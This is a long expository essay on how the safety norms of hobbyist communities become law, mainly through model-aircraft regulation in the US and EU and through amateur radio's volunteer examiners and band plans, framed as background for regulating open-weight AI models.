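# How the safety norms of hobbyist and open technical communities become law, and what this means for open-weight AI models

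## Safety norms, law, and the ways one becomes the other

Hobbyists and open technical communities, such as model flyers, radio amateurs, amateur biologists and people who publish free software, often write their own safety rules before any government does. Some of those rules become law, some remain voluntary, and some are displaced by rules that officials write. Model aviation shows how much a rule's legal status can change while its content barely changes. In 1981 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asked modellers to keep their aircraft below 400 feet. It did so in a short circular, *Model Aircraft Operating Standards*, whose stated purpose was to encourage "voluntary compliance". The same figure is now in a federal statute, the U.S. Code's *Exception for limited recreational operations of unmanned aircraft*, which Congress passed in 2018 and amended in 2024. Under the statute,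 people may fly small drones and model aircraft for fun without FAA certification if they meet eight conditions. One is a ceiling of 400 feet in uncontrolled airspace, unless the FAA has set or approved a different one. A modeller who ignores the ceiling loses the exception and falls under the general regulations for unmanned aircraft.

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone can download, run and modify, because its trained parameters (the numbers that determine its output) are publicly available. Developers of these models have worked out conventions for testing, documenting and releasing them, mostly without being legally required to. Legislators are now deciding whether to adopt those conventions as law, leave them alone or write different rules.

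### Norms, standards, licences, guidance and statutes

*Norms in Law and Economics*, a survey of the academic literature, repeats the legal scholar Robert Ellickson's warning that "norm" can mean what people normally do or what they must do to escape punishment. A safety norm involves both the habit and the threat of punishment. It is a rule for avoiding harm that a community writes or practises itself and that binds members without a statute. Flying on Sunday mornings is only a habit, but staying behind the safety line at the flying field is a norm, because the club can send home anyone who crosses it.

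Some norms are unwritten, and others come from a community body, meaning an association, foundation or club that writes a community's rules or speaks for it to government. One such body is the Academy of Model Aeronautics (AMA), the national association of American model flyers. Its *National Model Aircraft Safety Code* (2014) covers subjects as varied as alcohol, metal propellers and the distance between a free-flight launch and the car park.

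Four other kinds of rule can have the same content as a norm. They differ in who writes them and what happens to someone who breaks them.

| Kind of rule | Who writes it | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety norm | A community or its association | Loss of access, insurance or standing among members |
| Technical standard | A standards body, usually by a formal procedure | Customers, contracts and insurers; the state only where a law cites the standard |
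| Licence term | The owner of the rights in the licensed thing | The owner, who can sue or withdraw permission |
| Government guidance | A public agency | Nothing directly, though the agency may point to it when it enforces a binding rule |
| Statute | A legislature | Fines, prosecution or loss of a legal permission |

The line between a norm and a standard is partly procedural. Circular A-119 from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), as quoted in EMILSPEC's *NGS Environment*, defines a standard broadly to include the "common and repeated use of rules, conditions, guidelines, or characteristics" for products and processes. Most club safety codes would meet that definition. But OMB (2020) directs federal agencies to use standards from "voluntary consensus" bodies instead of ones the government writes for itself, except where that would conflict with law or be impractical.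 Such a body must be open to participants without discrimination, keep an adequate record for resolving objections, and be balanced enough that no single interest dominates. A code that a club's officers write for the club's own members could easily fail the balance requirement, however good its contents.

Licence terms look more like law than norms do because a court will enforce them, but they bind only the people who take the licence, and normally only the owner can act on a breach. If the owner never sues, users largely decide for themselves whether to follow the terms.

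### Why people follow rules that no court enforces

Model flyers have practical reasons to obey their safety code. They need somewhere to fly, and the Academy of Model Aeronautics (AMA) code requires every flight to follow both the code and any additional rules of the site. They also want insurance. An older version of the *AMA Safety Code* opens with the condition that flying must follow the code "in order for AMA Liability Protection to apply", so a member who breaks the code and hits a parked car may have to pay for the damage themselves.

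Reputation and mutual dependence are harder to observe, and the best-known evidence on them comes from a study of straying cattle. In *Of Coase and Cattle*, Ellickson (1986) studied how landowners in rural Shasta County, California, dealt with livestock that strayed onto a neighbour's land. In "open range" a cattle owner generally owed nothing for accidental trespass on unfenced land, while in "closed range" the owner was liable even without fault. The county's elected board could close the range one district at a time and had done so dozens of times since 1945, so Ellickson could look for changes in behaviour where the law had changed.

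He found none. In both kinds of district, residents believed that owners should be responsible for their animals and that neighbours should put up with small losses. Few knew the details of trespass law, and the insurance adjusters who settled claims barely used it. In most years nobody sued over trespassing livestock in the county's courts.

Ellickson's explanation is that these people could not avoid one another. They shared water supplies, fence repairs and a volunteer fire department, and expected to go on sharing them for decades, so a debt over hay could be repaid in some other way. Anyone who fell too far behind on such debts faced gossip first, then threats against their animals (six landowners readily told Ellickson they had threatened to kill a trespassing animal), complaints to county officials, and claims for money. Hiring a lawyer was the last resort and was itself considered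 bad manners.

The system's failure to restrain one rancher matters for how norms become law, because it led people who had managed without the law for years to turn to it. The rancher, whom Ellickson calls Frank Ellis, had lived in the county for about ten years and let his cattle roam. When gossip didn't change his behaviour, his neighbours reported him to the county cattlemen's association, guessing that he would at least care what other ranchers thought, but he didn't. One neighbour ended up in litigation with him, which they settled for $400 including legal fees. The neighbour then campaigned for the county to close the range, but the petition failed.

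Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who won the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, came to related conclusions by studying fisheries, irrigation systems and forests shared by many people. She found many groups that had governed such resources well for a long time, although economists had often assumed that users would ruin them unless the state or a private owner took charge. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on her work stresses that users should help make and enforce the rules, that insiders monitor better than outsiders, and that people are more likely to violate rules imposed from outside. The lasting arrangements also tended to have clear limits on who could use the resource, and penalties that began very low and rose with repeated offences. Governments also accepted the users' right to make rules.

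In her laboratory experiments, groups without those supports overused a shared resource. Ostrom and her colleagues gave groups of eight people tokens to invest in a resource that paid everyone less if the group invested too much. The group did best at 36 tokens in total, but standard game theory predicted that selfish players would invest 64. Players who could not communicate and saw only group totals invested even more than that. Letting people talk to each other was enough to reduce overuse.

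These findings may not fully carry over to safety. In Shasta County, most people who suffered from stray cattle also owned animals, so restraint evened out over time, and the losses were small and frequent. A model aircraft near an airport endangers passengers who belong to no flying club and cannot shame its pilot. Reason's *The Irrelevance of Law*, a review of the book that grew out of the cattle study, summarises Ellickson's thesis as the claim that close-knit groups develop rules which maximise their own members' welfare, and criticises him for not exploring where such rules come from. The restriction to members matters because neither Ellickson's evidence nor Ostrom's gives much reason to expect a community to protect outsiders as carefully as it protects itself, and regulators usually step in because of harm to outsiders.

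### Five routes into law, and displacement

A government that takes an interest in a community's norms may choose not to act. If it acts, the result usually fits one of six descriptions. In the first five, the norm or the community itself gets a place in the law.

- Recognition: the law permits an activity on condition that a community body's rules are followed. The FAA tells recreational drone flyers to follow the safety guidelines of an organisation it has recognised.
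- Delegation: a government agency hands tasks such as testing or monitoring to community volunteers. In the United States, volunteer radio amateurs run the examinations for amateur licences.
- Incorporation by reference: a law or regulation makes a privately written code binding by citing it. Some US states do this with the National Fire Protection Association's code for model rocketry.
- Codification: a legislature rewrites a community's practice as a legal duty in its own words. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act obliges manufacturers to have a policy for receiving and handling reports of security flaws, something security researchers had long pressed companies to do.
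- Exemption with an assigned role: the law leaves most of a community outside its duties and gives some members a named role with lighter ones. The same European act does this for open-source software, with the role of "steward" for organisations that support it.
- Displacement: the law sets its own rule, over or around the community's, without using the community's rule. The AMA's 2014 code limited height only near airports, whereas Congress applied its ceiling to uncontrolled airspace generally.

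Much of the practical difference between them is in who can change the rule afterwards. Under recognition, the community body still writes the rule, but with outside oversight. The American statute on recreational flying requires guidelines "developed in coordination with" the FAA, and since 2024 its definition of a community-based organisation has required FAA recognition. It also lets the FAA make general rules on the same subjects, including height. A regulator can therefore take back most of what a community gains from recognition on these terms.

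When a law incorporates a code by reference, it cites a particular edition, which can become outdated as the standards body revises the code. OMB accepts that an agency may have good reasons to keep an old edition, for instance when the new one would cost much more to follow than it is worth, but requires periodic reviews so that the choice is deliberate. Public access is another problem, because private bodies often hold copyright in their standards and sell copies, even when the text has become law. Since 2014, federal agencies that want to incorporate a standard have had to summarise it and explain how the public can obtain it. Many standards bodies now offer read-only access online.

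Once a legislature codifies a norm, the community no longer writes the rule, though it can lobby over the wording like anyone else. If the community's practice later improves, the statute stays the same until the legislature amends it.

Real statutes mix these outcomes. The recreational flying law recognises community guidelines, sets its own altitude limit, and provides for a safety test that the FAA or someone it designates must give. The Academy of Model Aeronautics' *Understanding the Requirements for Recreational Flyers*, part of an online course, teaches the resulting conditions. These include a federal rule on remote identification of drones, so a hobby association now spends some of its time explaining government rules to its members.

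### Custom in the courts

A norm can also acquire legal weight without action by a legislator or agency. When someone sues over an accident, the court may have to decide what reasonable care required, and the ordinary practice of the trade is evidence of that. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, addressed the strength of such evidence in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), which American judges still cite.

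In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale caught them off New Jersey. Each tug lost a barge. The weather bureau broadcast forecasts by radio twice a day, and four other tows had already taken shelter behind the Delaware Breakwater, at least some of them after hearing a forecast. The masters of the *Montrose* and the *Hooper* heard none because the only receivers on board were their own private sets, which did not work. Only one company on the coast supplied its tugs with radios; the others left radios to the crew.

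Judge Learned Hand ruled that the tug owner could be blamed even though the trade as a whole had not yet adopted receivers. He wrote that common practice is usually prudent, but that a whole trade may fall behind, and "Courts must in the end say what is required". The court held the tugs unseaworthy because they lacked working radios, and the tug owner shared liability for the losses with the barge owner, whose barges were leaky.

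That famous passage went further than the case needed. Hand also found that there was "no custom at all as to receiving sets", since some tugs had them and some did not. Because a few operators had thought the device necessary, the court could say that they were right and the rest "too slack". This part of the opinion may matter more for a community whose norms are young, because a court can hold everyone to a precaution that only the careful members take, even after the accident has happened.

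A written code does not settle the question either. In 2013 another federal appeals court, the Seventh Circuit, repeated that "even formal industry standards are not dispositive" in negligence cases. A member who followed the community's rules therefore has a good argument but could still lose, and breaking the rules gives the other side some evidence. Judges are still reluctant to condemn a whole trade. In a 1996 case about boat building, the First Circuit, citing Hand, said that a court needs good reason to find that an entire trade has lagged behind.

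## Recognition of community rules in model aviation

The Academy of Model Aeronautics had a safety code for more than seventy years before Congress gave such codes any effect in federal law. For most of that time, federal officials left model flyers alone, and in 2012 Congress wrote that practice into law. Over the next six years, hundreds of thousands of people bought drones without ever meeting the people who wrote the code. In 2018, Congress replaced the 2012 law with one that makes following a community's code one of eight conditions.

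### From contest rules to a safety code

The Academy of Model Aeronautics (AMA) began by organising contests. According to the AMA's own account, *The History of AMA's Safety Programming*, its founders mainly wanted national standards for competitions, and in the late 1930s they settled rule changes at conferences and by ballot. The safety code came with petrol-powered models, which had a separate association. AMA officers met that association's leaders in November 1937 because the two groups were duplicating each other's work. Under the plan they agreed, the AMA took over contests, rules and a safety code in 1938. Soon everyone applying for membership had to sign the code and pledge to fly safely.

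In the early years most members flew free-flight models, which nobody steers after launch. Control-line and radio-controlled models followed, and the AMA added rules for each. Its 1965 rule book had a general passage on the safety of pilots and spectators. The code in a form modellers would recognise today dates from 1972, and the AMA printed it on the back page of the 1973 rule book. A committee of members now reviews the code, and the AMA's Executive Council approves changes.

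Insurance gave the code much of its force, since a member who broke it lost the cover. Model Aviation's *Revised Insurance Summary* (1991) listed cover of up to $500,000 per accident for injuries and the same for property damage. The policy paid only after any other cover, such as a homeowner's policy, so it mattered most for large claims.

The safety code of the Academy of Model Aeronautics (AMA) also got its force from control over access to flying fields. An undated Smithsonian Magazine article put the AMA at 150,000 members in 2,500 chartered clubs, and a club can turn away anyone who flies dangerously. Other landowners can use the code too. Miami University in Ohio, for example, keeps the *AMA Member Safety Handbook* (2023) with its property policies. The handbook requires a safety line between aircraft and spectators, and generally requires powered models to stay at least 25 feet from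 anyone who isn't helping with the flight.

Beginners learned the rules at the field as well. Around 1990, Model Aviation announced a scheme that let clubs teach non-members for 30 days under the AMA's liability cover. All of this depended on beginners needing a club. Radio-controlled aeroplanes were hard to fly and needed somewhere to land, so novices who avoided the club usually broke their aeroplanes. A beginner whose drone hovers by itself and can take off from a back garden doesn't need a club for either instruction or space.

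### The federal circulars of 1972 and 1981

By 1972 the FAA had its own short list of standards for model flying, which the AMA's magazine printed that November. Airplanes and Rockets' *400' Altitude Model Aircraft Altitude Limit per FAA* reproduces the page. The FAA asked modellers to watch for full-size aircraft, choose sites well away from populated areas, stay below 400 feet, and keep three miles from an airport boundary unless the control tower or airport manager let them come closer. One of its stated reasons, "avoiding undue criticism from affected communities and airspace users", reads more like neighbourly advice than regulation.

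In its 1981 circular, the FAA kept the 400-foot figure but relaxed the airport rule, so that modellers flying within three miles of an airport only had to notify it. The FAA also asked them not to fly a model in front of spectators until it had been successfully flight tested. The first rule in the code that the Academy of Model Aeronautics (2001) sent to its members is a similar promise, though it is unclear which organization borrowed from the other.

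Neither circular carried a penalty. In 2007, the FAA told commercial operators of unmanned aircraft that mandatory rules applied to them, but it left hobbyists under the voluntary circular.

### Section 336 of the 2012 Act

Congress made this restraint compulsory in February 2012. Section 336 of the FAA Modernization and Reform Act barred the agency from making "any rule or regulation" about a model aircraft that met five conditions:

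- The operator flew it strictly as a hobby or for recreation.
- The operator followed "a community-based set of safety guidelines" and flew within the programming of a nationwide community-based organisation.
- It weighed no more than 55 pounds, with some exceptions.
- It gave way to manned aircraft and did not interfere with them.
- Before flying within five miles of an airport, the operator notified the airport and its control tower.

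The condition about guidelines was the unusual one, because Congress neither wrote the guidelines nor asked the FAA to approve them. *Congress Acts to Protect Aeromodeling* (Hanson, 2012) reprinted the congressional report's definition of a suitable organisation as a membership association that represents American aeromodellers, gives them comprehensive safety guidelines, works with schools and other aviation groups, and speaks for its members to government. The AMA fits that description very well. Rich Hanson, who then ran the AMA's government affairs and later became its president, told members that the Act protected flying under "a safety program such as AMA's".

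This recognition was generous because it let a private association largely decide what its members had to do to stay outside federal regulation. The FAA kept the power to act against anyone who endangered other aircraft. Hanson warned members about this and said the Act might be "one bite of the apple".

The Act worked much less well for people who belonged to no model aviation organization. In *Taylor v. Federal Aviation Administration*, Judge Merrick Garland's opinion for the D.C. Circuit (Garland, 2018) called section 336 a "safe harbor". Only a model aircraft that met all five conditions was exempt from new regulations. On that reading, someone who bought a drone in a shop and followed no safety code was never exempt. But an official watching a drone could not tell who its pilot was or whether the pilot followed a code.

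### Taylor v. Huerta and the return of registration

In December 2015 the FAA began requiring hobbyists to register if they flew anything weighing between 0.55 and 55 pounds, including model aeroplanes, so that it could identify the pilots. They had to give a name and addresses, pay $5 and mark each aircraft with a number. Those who did not register risked fines and up to three years in prison. Clubs had brought earlier beginners into aviation's safety culture. According to The Robot Report, Michael Huerta, then head of the FAA, told a conference that the agency needed to do the same for drone enthusiasts.

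John Taylor, a hobbyist near Washington, D.C., challenged the FAA's registration requirement in court without a lawyer and won. Brett Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice, wrote the May 2017 opinion in *Taylor v. Huerta*. "Statutory interpretation does not get much simpler", he wrote. Kavanaugh (2017) reasoned that Congress had barred any rule regarding a model aircraft, and that the registration requirement was such a rule. The FAA had even copied its definition of "model aircraft" from section 336, where Congress set out the ban.

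Much older statutes require all aircraft to register, and the FAA argued that it had previously chosen not to enforce them against hobbyists and was now doing so. Kavanaugh answered that the agency had never read those statutes as covering models, and that it had created a new system, with new fees and penalties, for people who previously had no dealings with it. The FAA's second defence was that the 2012 Act also aimed to improve aviation safety. Kavanaugh accepted that registration might help with that, but said the court had to follow the text, which Congress could change if it wished.

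Taylor lost the other half of his case. The FAA's 1981 circular had been voluntary advice, but the version that replaced it in 2015, 91-57A, said that model aircraft "must not" fly in the restricted zone around Washington without authorisation. Taylor argued that this order was also a forbidden rule. He had filed about two months after the 60-day deadline, so the court did not decide the point, and no other court had ruled on it.

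Taylor's victory over the registration rule lasted only months, because Congress restored the rule later in 2017 through the annual defence act. Taylor also challenged Part 107, the FAA's 2016 regulation for small drones, and lost in July 2018 because the regulation did not apply to model aircraft that met the five conditions.

### The argument over repeal

The AMA's protection now depended on Congress keeping section 336. In April 2018 the Commercial Drone Alliance, which represents commercial operators, asked Congress to replace it with language that would let the FAA regulate recreational drones in "a common sense way". In *The Argument Over Section 336*, McNabb (2018) linked the demand to a run of bad publicity for the drone industry, after which some commercial operators wanted stricter rules for hobbyists and more enforcement. Delivery companies, for example, have to share low airspace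 with hobbyists, and the public may not distinguish between the two when something goes wrong.

The AMA replied the next day. Its spokesman, Chad Budreau, said that it safely managed 200,000 members, which spared an overstretched FAA the work, and helped educate other drone owners through a campaign called Know Before You Fly. He argued that hobbyists had long produced innovations for the rest of aviation and that profit-making companies should not dictate the rules for a hobby with such a long safety record. He gave no accident figures. The AMA was open to clarifying section 336 and accepted remote identification for the more capable drones.

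The Academy of Model Aeronautics (AMA) represented only a minority of registered hobbyists, which strengthened the case for repeal. *Drone Registrations Have Soared to a Sky-High Milestone* (Vanian, 2018) reports that 878,000 hobbyists had registered with the FAA by January 2018. Even with 200,000 members, the AMA would have represented fewer than a quarter of them, and that membership figure may be too high. Slides shown to the Alaska Legislature (2016) listed 175,000 members two years earlier. The Academy's *AMA Executive Council Meeting Minutes* (2025) record a peak of about 150,000 in 2002 and a decline of 2 to 3% a year since. That would leave roughly 90,000 to 110,000 members in 2018, or about one for every nine registered hobbyists. The public figures may have included youth members or others the council did not count, but the minutes do not explain the difference.

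Budreau's argument may well have been right about people in the AMA's programme, but Budreau proposed little beyond an education campaign for the several hundred thousand hobbyists outside the programme. Congress repealed section 336 in October 2018.

### The eight conditions of section 44809

The replacement, section 44809 of title 49 of the U.S. Code, still lets people fly for fun without FAA certification. The table compares its conditions with the 2012 ones and includes practical explanations from the FAA's June 2025 circular 91-57D.

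| Condition | In practice | Under section 336 |
|---|---|---|
| Fly strictly for recreation | No payment of any kind and no flight that helps a business; teaching and research at schools and universities count as recreation | Much the same |
| Follow a community body's safety guidelines | The body must develop them in coordination with the FAA | Guidelines needed no FAA involvement |
| Keep the aircraft in sight | The pilot, or an observer standing close by, must see it without binoculars; a pilot wearing video goggles needs an observer | Part of the definition of a model aircraft |
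| Give way to manned aircraft | The pilot must know where the aircraft is at all times | The same |
| Get authorisation before flying in controlled airspace, such as that around busy airports | Usually a near-instant automated approval through an app | Notice to the airport within five miles |
| Stay below 400 feet in uncontrolled airspace | The height counts from the ground, so a rooftop launch gains nothing; approved sites can go higher | No ceiling |
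| Pass a safety test | The pilot takes it online and must be able to show proof | No test |
| Register and mark the aircraft | Applies above 0.55 pounds; one number covers all of a hobbyist's small aircraft | Barred until Congress intervened in 2017 |

Congress kept the structure of section 336, an exemption for those who meet a list of conditions, but filled most of the list with its own requirements and removed the ban on new rules. Only the condition on guidelines still depends on what a community writes. A flight that fails any condition falls under the FAA's ordinary rules, usually Part 107.

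The 2024 amendments reduced the community's role a little further. The original text named community-based organisations among those who could give the safety test. Now the FAA or someone it designates gives the test, though it may still designate a community body.

### How the FAA recognises a community body

In 2018 Congress gave the FAA 180 days to publish its criteria for recognising community bodies, but the agency took four years. According to *AMA recognized as the first official CBO* (Academy of Model Aeronautics, 2022), the FAA published the criteria in October 2022 and recognised the AMA, the first body to apply, on 15 November. Until the FAA published the criteria, it had no procedure for recognising the organisations to which the statute referred flyers.

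An applicant for FAA recognition must be a tax-exempt membership association whose mission is to further model aviation. It must support local clubs, help them develop flying sites, and have comprehensive safety guidelines. The FAA estimates that a decision may take up to 90 days. Schools usually won't qualify because their mission is education, but they can fly under another organization's guidelines.

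The guidelines must be consistent with the eight statutory conditions. In the circular, the FAA also recommends that they cover many other subjects, including buffers between aircraft and people, checks before and after flight, lighting at night, alcohol, lost radio signals and a scheme for reporting incidents. The FAA states that the circular is not legally binding, but an association that needs its approval will probably follow most of the recommendations.

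If a recognised body later rewrites its guidelines without coordinating with the FAA, the agency will notify it of the problem and can withdraw recognition if the body doesn't fix it. People may do only the kinds of flying that their chosen guidelines address, so anyone relying on guidelines that don't mention night flying must not fly at night.

In early 2026 the FAA listed four recognised bodies: the AMA, the First Person View Freedom Coalition, the Flite Test Community Association and STEM+C Inc. Recreational flyers must follow the guidelines of one of these bodies but do not have to join any of them. They should be able to tell an inspector or police officer which guidelines they are following on a given flight.

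This solved a legal problem that section 336 had left open, since a newcomer can now comply without paying dues. But non-members lack the incentives that had made people follow the code. They have no AMA insurance to lose and often no club to expel them. If they ignore the guidelines they have supposedly adopted, only the FAA or the police can act, and only if someone notices the violation.

### Remote ID and the exempt flying areas

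Hobbyists also have to comply with Remote ID, a separate federal rule that requires drones to broadcast their identity and location by radio. The FAA has fully enforced it since March 2024. Manufacturers build the transmitter into some drones, and owners of older or home-built aircraft can buy a module and move it between aircraft.

An aircraft without a Remote ID transmitter may fly only inside an FAA-Recognized Identification Area, usually a club field. These areas are separate from "fixed sites", where the FAA has approved recreational flying in controlled airspace, above 400 feet, or with models over 55 pounds. A club may need both, because fixed-site approval does not exempt anyone from Remote ID and an identification area does not give permission to use the airspace.

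Recognised bodies can apply for either kind of site, and the AMA applies on behalf of its clubs. Recognition therefore helps a body secure places to fly, as well as respect for its code. For someone with old model aeroplanes that lack Remote ID, the club field may be the only place to fly legally without buying a module. That is a good reason to join, but it doesn't apply to newcomers whose drones have Remote ID built in.

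The details of the statute can still cause problems for clubs. The FAA reads it as allowing fixed sites in Class E airspace only where that airspace reaches the ground around an airport. In October 2025 the AMA's executive director reported that about 25 clubs in other Class E areas had no authorisation to fly. A congressman was drafting a bill to fix this, and the FAA had asked the AMA to help with the wording.

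### Newcomers who never join the club

The AMA is still far smaller than the population it would need to reach. It had 89,000 adult and senior members at the end of September 2025. The FAA counted about 323,000 active recreational registrants for that year, down from 392,000 in 2024, while its *Drones by the Numbers* (2025) listed 371,334 recreational registrations in November. By either count, AMA members would make up about a quarter of the total even if all of them had registered.

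That share seems to have grown since 2018 because casual drone owners have dropped out much faster than AMA members, whose numbers have also kept falling. The FAA thinks less active hobbyists may be leaving the market. New AMA members do not stay long. Hanson told the AMA's council that annual turnover had been 25 to 30% in the 1990s and was now 50 to 60%. Departing members most often cited cost, complications with government and their experience of the hobby.

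The safety test reaches people outside clubs, but uptake was slow at first. In March 2022, DroneXL (2022) reported FAA figures of 220,891 completed tests and 529,820 recreational registrations, so at most 42% of registered hobbyists had passed a test that the law required of all of them. By the end of 2025, the number of completed tests had risen above 1.25 million. Certificates never expire, and the FAA warns against using this total to measure the hobby's growth. A certificate also does not show that its holder follows any community's guidelines, and there seem to be no figures on how many holders do.

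Reports of drone sightings cannot show whether people who fly outside clubs are more dangerous than club members, because a pilot who sees a drone from a cockpit rarely learns who was flying it. Kavanaugh noted in 2017 that safety incidents had risen as drones became popular. An undated list in Optics Mag, a weak source, puts sightings reported to the FAA at more than 100 a month.

Europe ties recognition more closely to membership than the United States does. Article 16 of the European Union's drone regulation, Implementing Regulation 2019/947, lets national authorities authorise flying within model clubs and associations based on the association's own procedures. In return, the association takes some responsibility for everyone who flies under its authorisation. It must make sure its pilots know the limits, act when it learns that one has broken them, and report the pilot to the authority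 if necessary. Britain kept the provision after leaving the EU, and its Civil Aviation Authority has authorised several national associations. Newcomers who don't join a club or association fly under the ordinary drone rules, whereas in the United States they can rely on a community organisation's code without joining the organisation.

### Security rules since 2025

The newest threats to the hobby have more to do with where equipment is made than with how people fly it. In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which approves radio equipment, added foreign-made drones and their critical components to its list of products that pose an unacceptable security risk. The FCC said people could keep using drones they owned and shops could keep selling models it had already approved, but new foreign models could no longer get approval. The Academy of Model Aeronautics' *FCC Foreign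 UAS & UAS Component Decision* (2025) called the news concerning because virtually all model components come from abroad.

Tariffs followed in August 2026. *100% Drone Tariff Could Force Users to Buy American* (Daleo, 2026) reported that the White House justified them on national security grounds. In *Expansion of Tariffs on UAS* (2026), the Academy of Model Aeronautics told members to expect a 25% duty on imported aircraft up to about 55 pounds and 100% on heavier ones from 3 September. Motors, batteries and radio links would face a 25% duty from February 2027. The Academy argued that models flown within sight of their pilots do not pose the risks these measures address.

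Both measures work through a chokepoint, meaning a supplier, platform or service that many users depend on and that the law can regulate in their place. Here the chokepoint is the import trade. Officials can enforce a tariff without finding individual hobbyists, so the measures reach newcomers and members of the Academy of Model Aeronautics (AMA) alike. But hobbyists pay the same duty whether or not they follow the safety code. The FAA is also tightening limits on where people can fly. The AMA told members in 2026 that the agency had proposed rules for restricting drone flights around critical infrastructure.

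One agency's recognition of community rules carries little weight with another, as the treatment of large model aircraft shows. Under section 44809, people may fly models of 55 pounds or more from a fixed site if they follow a community body's standards that the FAA has approved. In July 2026 the FCC (2026) asked for comments on banning imports and sales of foreign-made "military-grade" drones, with proposed categories that included any unmanned aircraft weighing 55 pounds or more. The Academy of Model Aeronautics' *Make Your Voice Heard* (2026) objected that members had flown such models safely for decades, and gave them templates for comments to the FCC, due by 2 September. The ban would not stop people from flying large models they already owned.

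## Delegation of testing and monitoring in amateur radio

Unlike model flyers, radio amateurs have needed a federal licence since 1912, so most of their norms developed within a licensing system. The FCC, which now runs that system, relies on volunteers to write and mark the licence examinations and to listen for rule violations. It can still fine operators and revoke licences, but has often been slow to do so.

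### Clubs, interference and the Radio Act of 1912

The main harm amateurs have to avoid is interference. Two stations on the same frequency can make each other unintelligible, and in the early days of wireless an amateur could drown out a ship calling for help. Before 1912, anyone in the United States could transmit without a licence, using a call sign they made up, and local clubs tried to stop their members from talking over each other.

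Congress passed the Radio Act of 1912 four months after the *Titanic* sank. The Act required separate licences for the operator and the station. It also limited private stations to one kilowatt of power and to wavelengths of 200 metres or less, which kept amateurs off the longer waves that ships and the navy used.

Officials enforced the Act unevenly. Around 1916 W. T. Scofield, a professional telegrapher in Stamford, Connecticut, went on the air with a call sign he had made up. The local radio inspector warned him and gave him a temporary licence on the spot. Scofield carried on without applying for a permanent one, and a federal court fined him $5 plus costs. Hiram Percy Maxim testified as an expert and waived his fee. In 1914 Maxim had co-founded the American Radio Relay League (ARRL), now the national association of American amateurs. He wanted the courts to see amateurs as self-policing.

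The Atlanta Radio Club policed itself by electing an inspector to examine members' stations and adopting operating rules that went beyond the government's. But its members also routinely broke the legal wavelength limit, reasoning that Atlanta was too far from the coast for them to disturb anyone. A senior member who was also a government official described all this in a government bulletin.

### Good amateur practice and band plans

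Amateurs' customs get most of their legal force from one clause in the federal rules. eCFR's *Part 97—Amateur Radio Service*, the government's online text of those rules, requires every station to operate "in accordance with good engineering and good amateur practice" wherever no specific rule applies. Part 97 does not define that phrase, although it defines nearly fifty other terms.

The clause matters most for band plans, which are agreements among amateurs on how to divide a band of frequencies. The FCC decides which types of transmission are allowed in each broad segment, and amateurs settle the finer divisions so that, for example, digital signals don't interfere with Morse code. No station has an exclusive right to a frequency, and operators are legally required to cooperate in choosing channels.

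In 1983 the chief of the FCC's Private Radio Bureau linked band plans to the clause requiring good amateur practice. In a statement quoted in ARRL's *Rule request clarification* (1998), the chief reasoned that because amateurs widely accept the plans, operating out of harmony with one and thereby interfering with other amateurs "is not good amateur practice". On this reading, ignoring a plan breaks the federal rule only if it causes interference to other amateurs. Amateurs can redraw a plan without asking the FCC, and the legal duty changes with it.

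This was only one official's view, and in April 1998 the ARRL asked the FCC to confirm it. The request went further than the 1983 statement. As ARRL (1998) described it to members, operating against a plan would violate the rules if it caused interference or otherwise harmed people following the plan. The ARRL also wanted the FCC to acknowledge that amateurs should know and follow the plans for the bands they use.

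The FCC treated the request as a petition to change the rules and invited comments. Some commenters concluded that the League, or the volunteers who coordinate relay stations, would gain the power to make binding rules. The League replied that band plans should stay voluntary and had only the force amateurs chose to give them. This position is hard to reconcile with its request that the FCC declare that departing from a plan can break the law.

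The FCC ruled on the request in a 1999 order that also covered several other amateur matters. The FCC later cited the order as an example of its long-standing practice of allowing amateurs flexibility, which suggests that the order did not give the League the broad endorsement it wanted.

The citation appears in the FCC's *Rulemaking under Part 97 of the Communications Act of 1934, as amended* (2004), in which the agency declined to replace the vague duty with a numerical limit. Two amateurs, Michael Lonneke and Melvin Ladisky, had asked it to limit the bandwidth of voice signals on most shortwave frequencies to 2.8 kHz for single sideband (a common, efficient method) and 5.6 kHz for AM. They complained that some operators deliberately transmitted wide signals to clear nearby frequencies during contests, and that others used extra bandwidth for high-fidelity sound. They also said the FCC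 had sent warning letters about wide signals without ever specifying a standard.

Most commenters opposed the limits, some because fixed figures could hamper new transmission methods. The FCC agreed that the proposal would discourage experimentation, and it praised voluntary band planning for letting amateurs "reallocate" frequencies as their interests changed. It found the existing rules adequate, including the one on good amateur practice, but did not tell Lonneke and Ladisky how wide a signal had to be to break them.

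Repeaters, the relay stations that extend the range of small radios, have a firmer rule. Amateurs in each area, not the FCC, decide whom to recognise as frequency coordinator, and the coordinator recommends channels for repeaters. If two repeaters interfere with each other and only one has the coordinator's recommendation, the owner of the one without it is primarily responsible for fixing the problem.

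### Volunteer examiners

FCC staff used to give the amateur examinations at field offices on a few days each year. Congress authorised volunteer examiners in 1982, and the FCC wrote the rules for the new system the following year. Organisations called volunteer-examiner coordinators run the examinations under written agreements with the agency. The FCC's *Amendments to the Amateur Service Rules Including Amendments for Examination Credit* (1997) reported sixteen coordinators and more than 100,000 test elements a year, an element being a single written paper or, at that time, a Morse test.

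Amateurs write the exam questions. The coordinators jointly maintain one pool of questions for each of the three written papers, and only examiners with a high enough class of licence may contribute. Each pool must contain at least ten times as many questions as one paper uses, and the coordinators must publish it before anyone draws a paper from it. The entry-level paper has 35 questions, so its pool has at least 350, and a candidate must get 26 right to pass. Anyone who memorises the whole pool can pass without understanding much about radio.

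At least three examiners, each accredited by a coordinator, run every session. They watch the candidate throughout and mark the paper immediately, or as soon as practical if the candidate sat it remotely. Examiners must be adults who have never had an amateur licence revoked or suspended, and they may not examine their own relatives or take money beyond their expenses.

Several checks guard against fraud. Three examiners must certify each successful candidate, and each is accountable for the whole examination. The coordinator then screens the paperwork, resolves discrepancies, sends the results to the FCC and keeps the records for at least 15 months. The FCC can retest anyone and cancel the licence of a person who fails or doesn't turn up. Examiners who cheat or take improper payment risk losing their own licences.

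In the 1997 proceeding, the W5YI coordinator proposed that only the session manager sign the certificate. The ARRL objected, and an Anchorage club pointed out that the other examiners would escape liability. The FCC kept the requirement that three examiners sign, which it regarded as a key safeguard, but let them divide the practical work.

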